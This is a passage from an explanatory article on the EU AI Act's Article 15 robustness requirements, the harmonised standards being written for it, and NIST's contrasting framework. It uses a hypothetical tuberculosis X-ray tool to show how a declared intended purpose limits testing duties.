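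Some systems may never have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. If a company lawfully sells one unit of its X-ray model in the EU before August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Medical device law still applies, and systems intended for public authorities must comply with the Act by 2 August 2030 in any case.

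This exemption depends on the system's design, not on its deployment context. A model would stay exempt even if the hospital using it replaced its machines and started treating a different mix of patients, which are the changes that matter most on the context-bound reading.

The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where the safety laws for regulated products can apply instead of parts of the Act, including Article 15. It can allow this only if those laws protect people at least as well.

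### A standard that doesn't exist yet

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail to *harmonised standards*, technical documents that companies can choose to follow. Under the European Commission's request for these standards, once a standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The writers of the robustness standard will therefore strongly influence which changes companies test for.

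No harmonised standard on robustness exists yet. According to the Council of the EU, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to finish their AI standards. In a December 2025 guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still expected a single standard to cover both accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, describes the draft of that standard as including a method for adapting general requirements to particular domains. Comments on the draft closed in January 2026.

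The standards bodies have since divided the work. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists transparency as the subject of the part that had covered accuracy and robustness. Robustness and accuracy now have separate projects, both with a start date of 4 August 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute.

The first standard written for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It applies from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard concerns how a company organises its work, so a company could follow it and still not know how many cases its tool misses in children.

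The robustness standard may also be published before the committee has dealt with every objection. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards can temporarily skip the formal vote if an earlier consultation is positive. Comments from that consultation then have to wait for the next version. The European Ombudsman has also looked into a complaint about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts.

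AESIA's non-binding guide shows, in one example, what a precise test might look like for software that detects false complaints. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and checks how much the results vary. This specifies the range of changes exactly, but random word changes are a poor imitation of how people in another region might describe the same crime.

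AESIA also wants high-risk systems to detect when they are operating outside the domain of their intended purpose. Fang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar inputs imply that no method can guarantee such detection for every possible input. Providers can more easily meet the demand when a limit depends on something software can read directly, such as a patient's age.

### Standards for particular contexts

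According to *Lost in Vagueness*, a technical report on neural networks, which the European standards bodies have adopted, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this definition covers every context, so no model could meet it. The paper also criticises Article 15 of the EU AI Act for setting general goals without metrics or thresholds, which leaves providers to choose their own and could lead to superficial compliance.

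*Lost in Vagueness* compares two studies to show why one general standard isn't enough. Both used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. The first looked for kidney cancer in tissue samples and tested the model against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The second trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. An instruction to "test for robustness" would fit both studies, although they tested for different things.

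The paper proposes keeping general standards for shared terms and principles and adding detailed standards for each domain. The detailed standards would list the changes that matter in that domain, their causes and ways to deal with them. The list would depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. A repository would collect recommended tests, and providers could suggest new ones without waiting for the standard to be revised.

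These lists would let a provider check what counts as "reasonably expected", but they might leave out important changes. A standard based on the kidney study might concentrate on attacks, but the models in *WILDS* that looked for cancer in tissue images lost about 23 points of accuracy at a new hospital without being attacked. Sellers might also suggest mainly tests that their own products pass. The paper limits this risk by treating their suggestions as information until the standards bodies adopt them.

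### Models with no single purpose

A general-purpose language model has no single intended purpose that determines which changes in context it must withstand. The EU AI Act therefore has separate rules for such models. Their providers must tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. If a model poses what the Act calls *systemic risk*, its provider must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft or tampering, and evaluate it, including by simulating attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses these Article 55 duties alongside Article 15. Article 55 contains no general duty to keep a model accurate when its context changes.

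The robustness requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act begins to apply when somebody gives a model a high-risk purpose. If a company uses a language model to build software that ranks job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet Article 15 for the whole system. This fits the view that robustness should be judged within the deployment context, since the company knows far more than the model's developer about which applicants and documents to expect.

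This approach leaves a gap when users choose the purpose themselves. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who asked chatbots about symptoms did no better than people who used their usual sources. Many people ask such questions using chatbots that aren't sold as medical devices. If the provider doesn't present its chatbot as a medical tool, Article 15 may never apply to that use, however common it is.

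EU legislators have taken a different approach to AI systems that create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Omnibus bans certain systems of this kind from 2 December 2026. The ban can cover a system whose provider never intended this use if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators could apply a similar test to medical questions, though it is much harder to define a good answer about chest pain than to identify a banned image.

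### The American framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances, which can include uses that nobody anticipated at first. The framework adds that a system should minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

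Like the AI Act, NIST's framework thus distinguishes performing well from limiting harm. But the Act's requirement to limit harm extends only to foreseeable misuse, while NIST's definition of robustness also covers unexpected uses. If Westlea used the tuberculosis tool on children and the company had no reason to expect it, any resulting harm would still count against the tool's robustness in NIST's sense. The framework is voluntary, however, so the company would face no penalty under it.

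In July 2024, NIST published a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework that covers generative AI. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither document changed the framework's definition of robustness.

### Narrow purposes and impossible tests

A provider can still gain from declaring a narrow purpose. The rule on advertising makes this less attractive, because a company that tells regulators its tool is only for adults can't market it to hospitals for patients of all ages. The duty to reduce foreseeable risks also helps. If the tuberculosis tool refuses children's X-rays and a radiologist reads them instead, the narrow purpose protects the children.

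If every company excludes children, no company has to collect data on them, and children may never get a tool that works. Duties on individual providers can't solve this, so public funding for data on neglected groups might do more.

Legislators can also make a provider's label matter less. Under the Omnibus, an AI component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, even though the provider's declared purpose is also relevant. This classification helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A robustness standard could similarly require tests for any failure that hospitals are likely to encounter and that would seriously harm patients, whatever purpose the label gives.

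A duty that is too wide creates a different problem, because even the foreseeable conditions in one hospital can be too many to test separately. Five types of X-ray machine, four age groups and three staff shifts make 60 combinations. Testing the X-ray model on 1,000 images for each would take 60,000 images with verified diagnoses. A provider has to decide which combinations matter most, and phrases such as "as resilient as possible" don't define how much is enough.

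No amount of testing could prove a system safe in settings that nobody has foreseen. AESIA quotes a recital to the Act that suggests a more practical safeguard, a mechanism that safely stops a system when it operates outside "predetermined boundaries". Testers can check whether the tuberculosis tool rejects a child's X-ray or an image from an unlisted machine, but not whether it would reject every image it should. For unforeseen settings, it makes more sense to require providers to watch for failures and respond quickly than to require proof of safety before sale.
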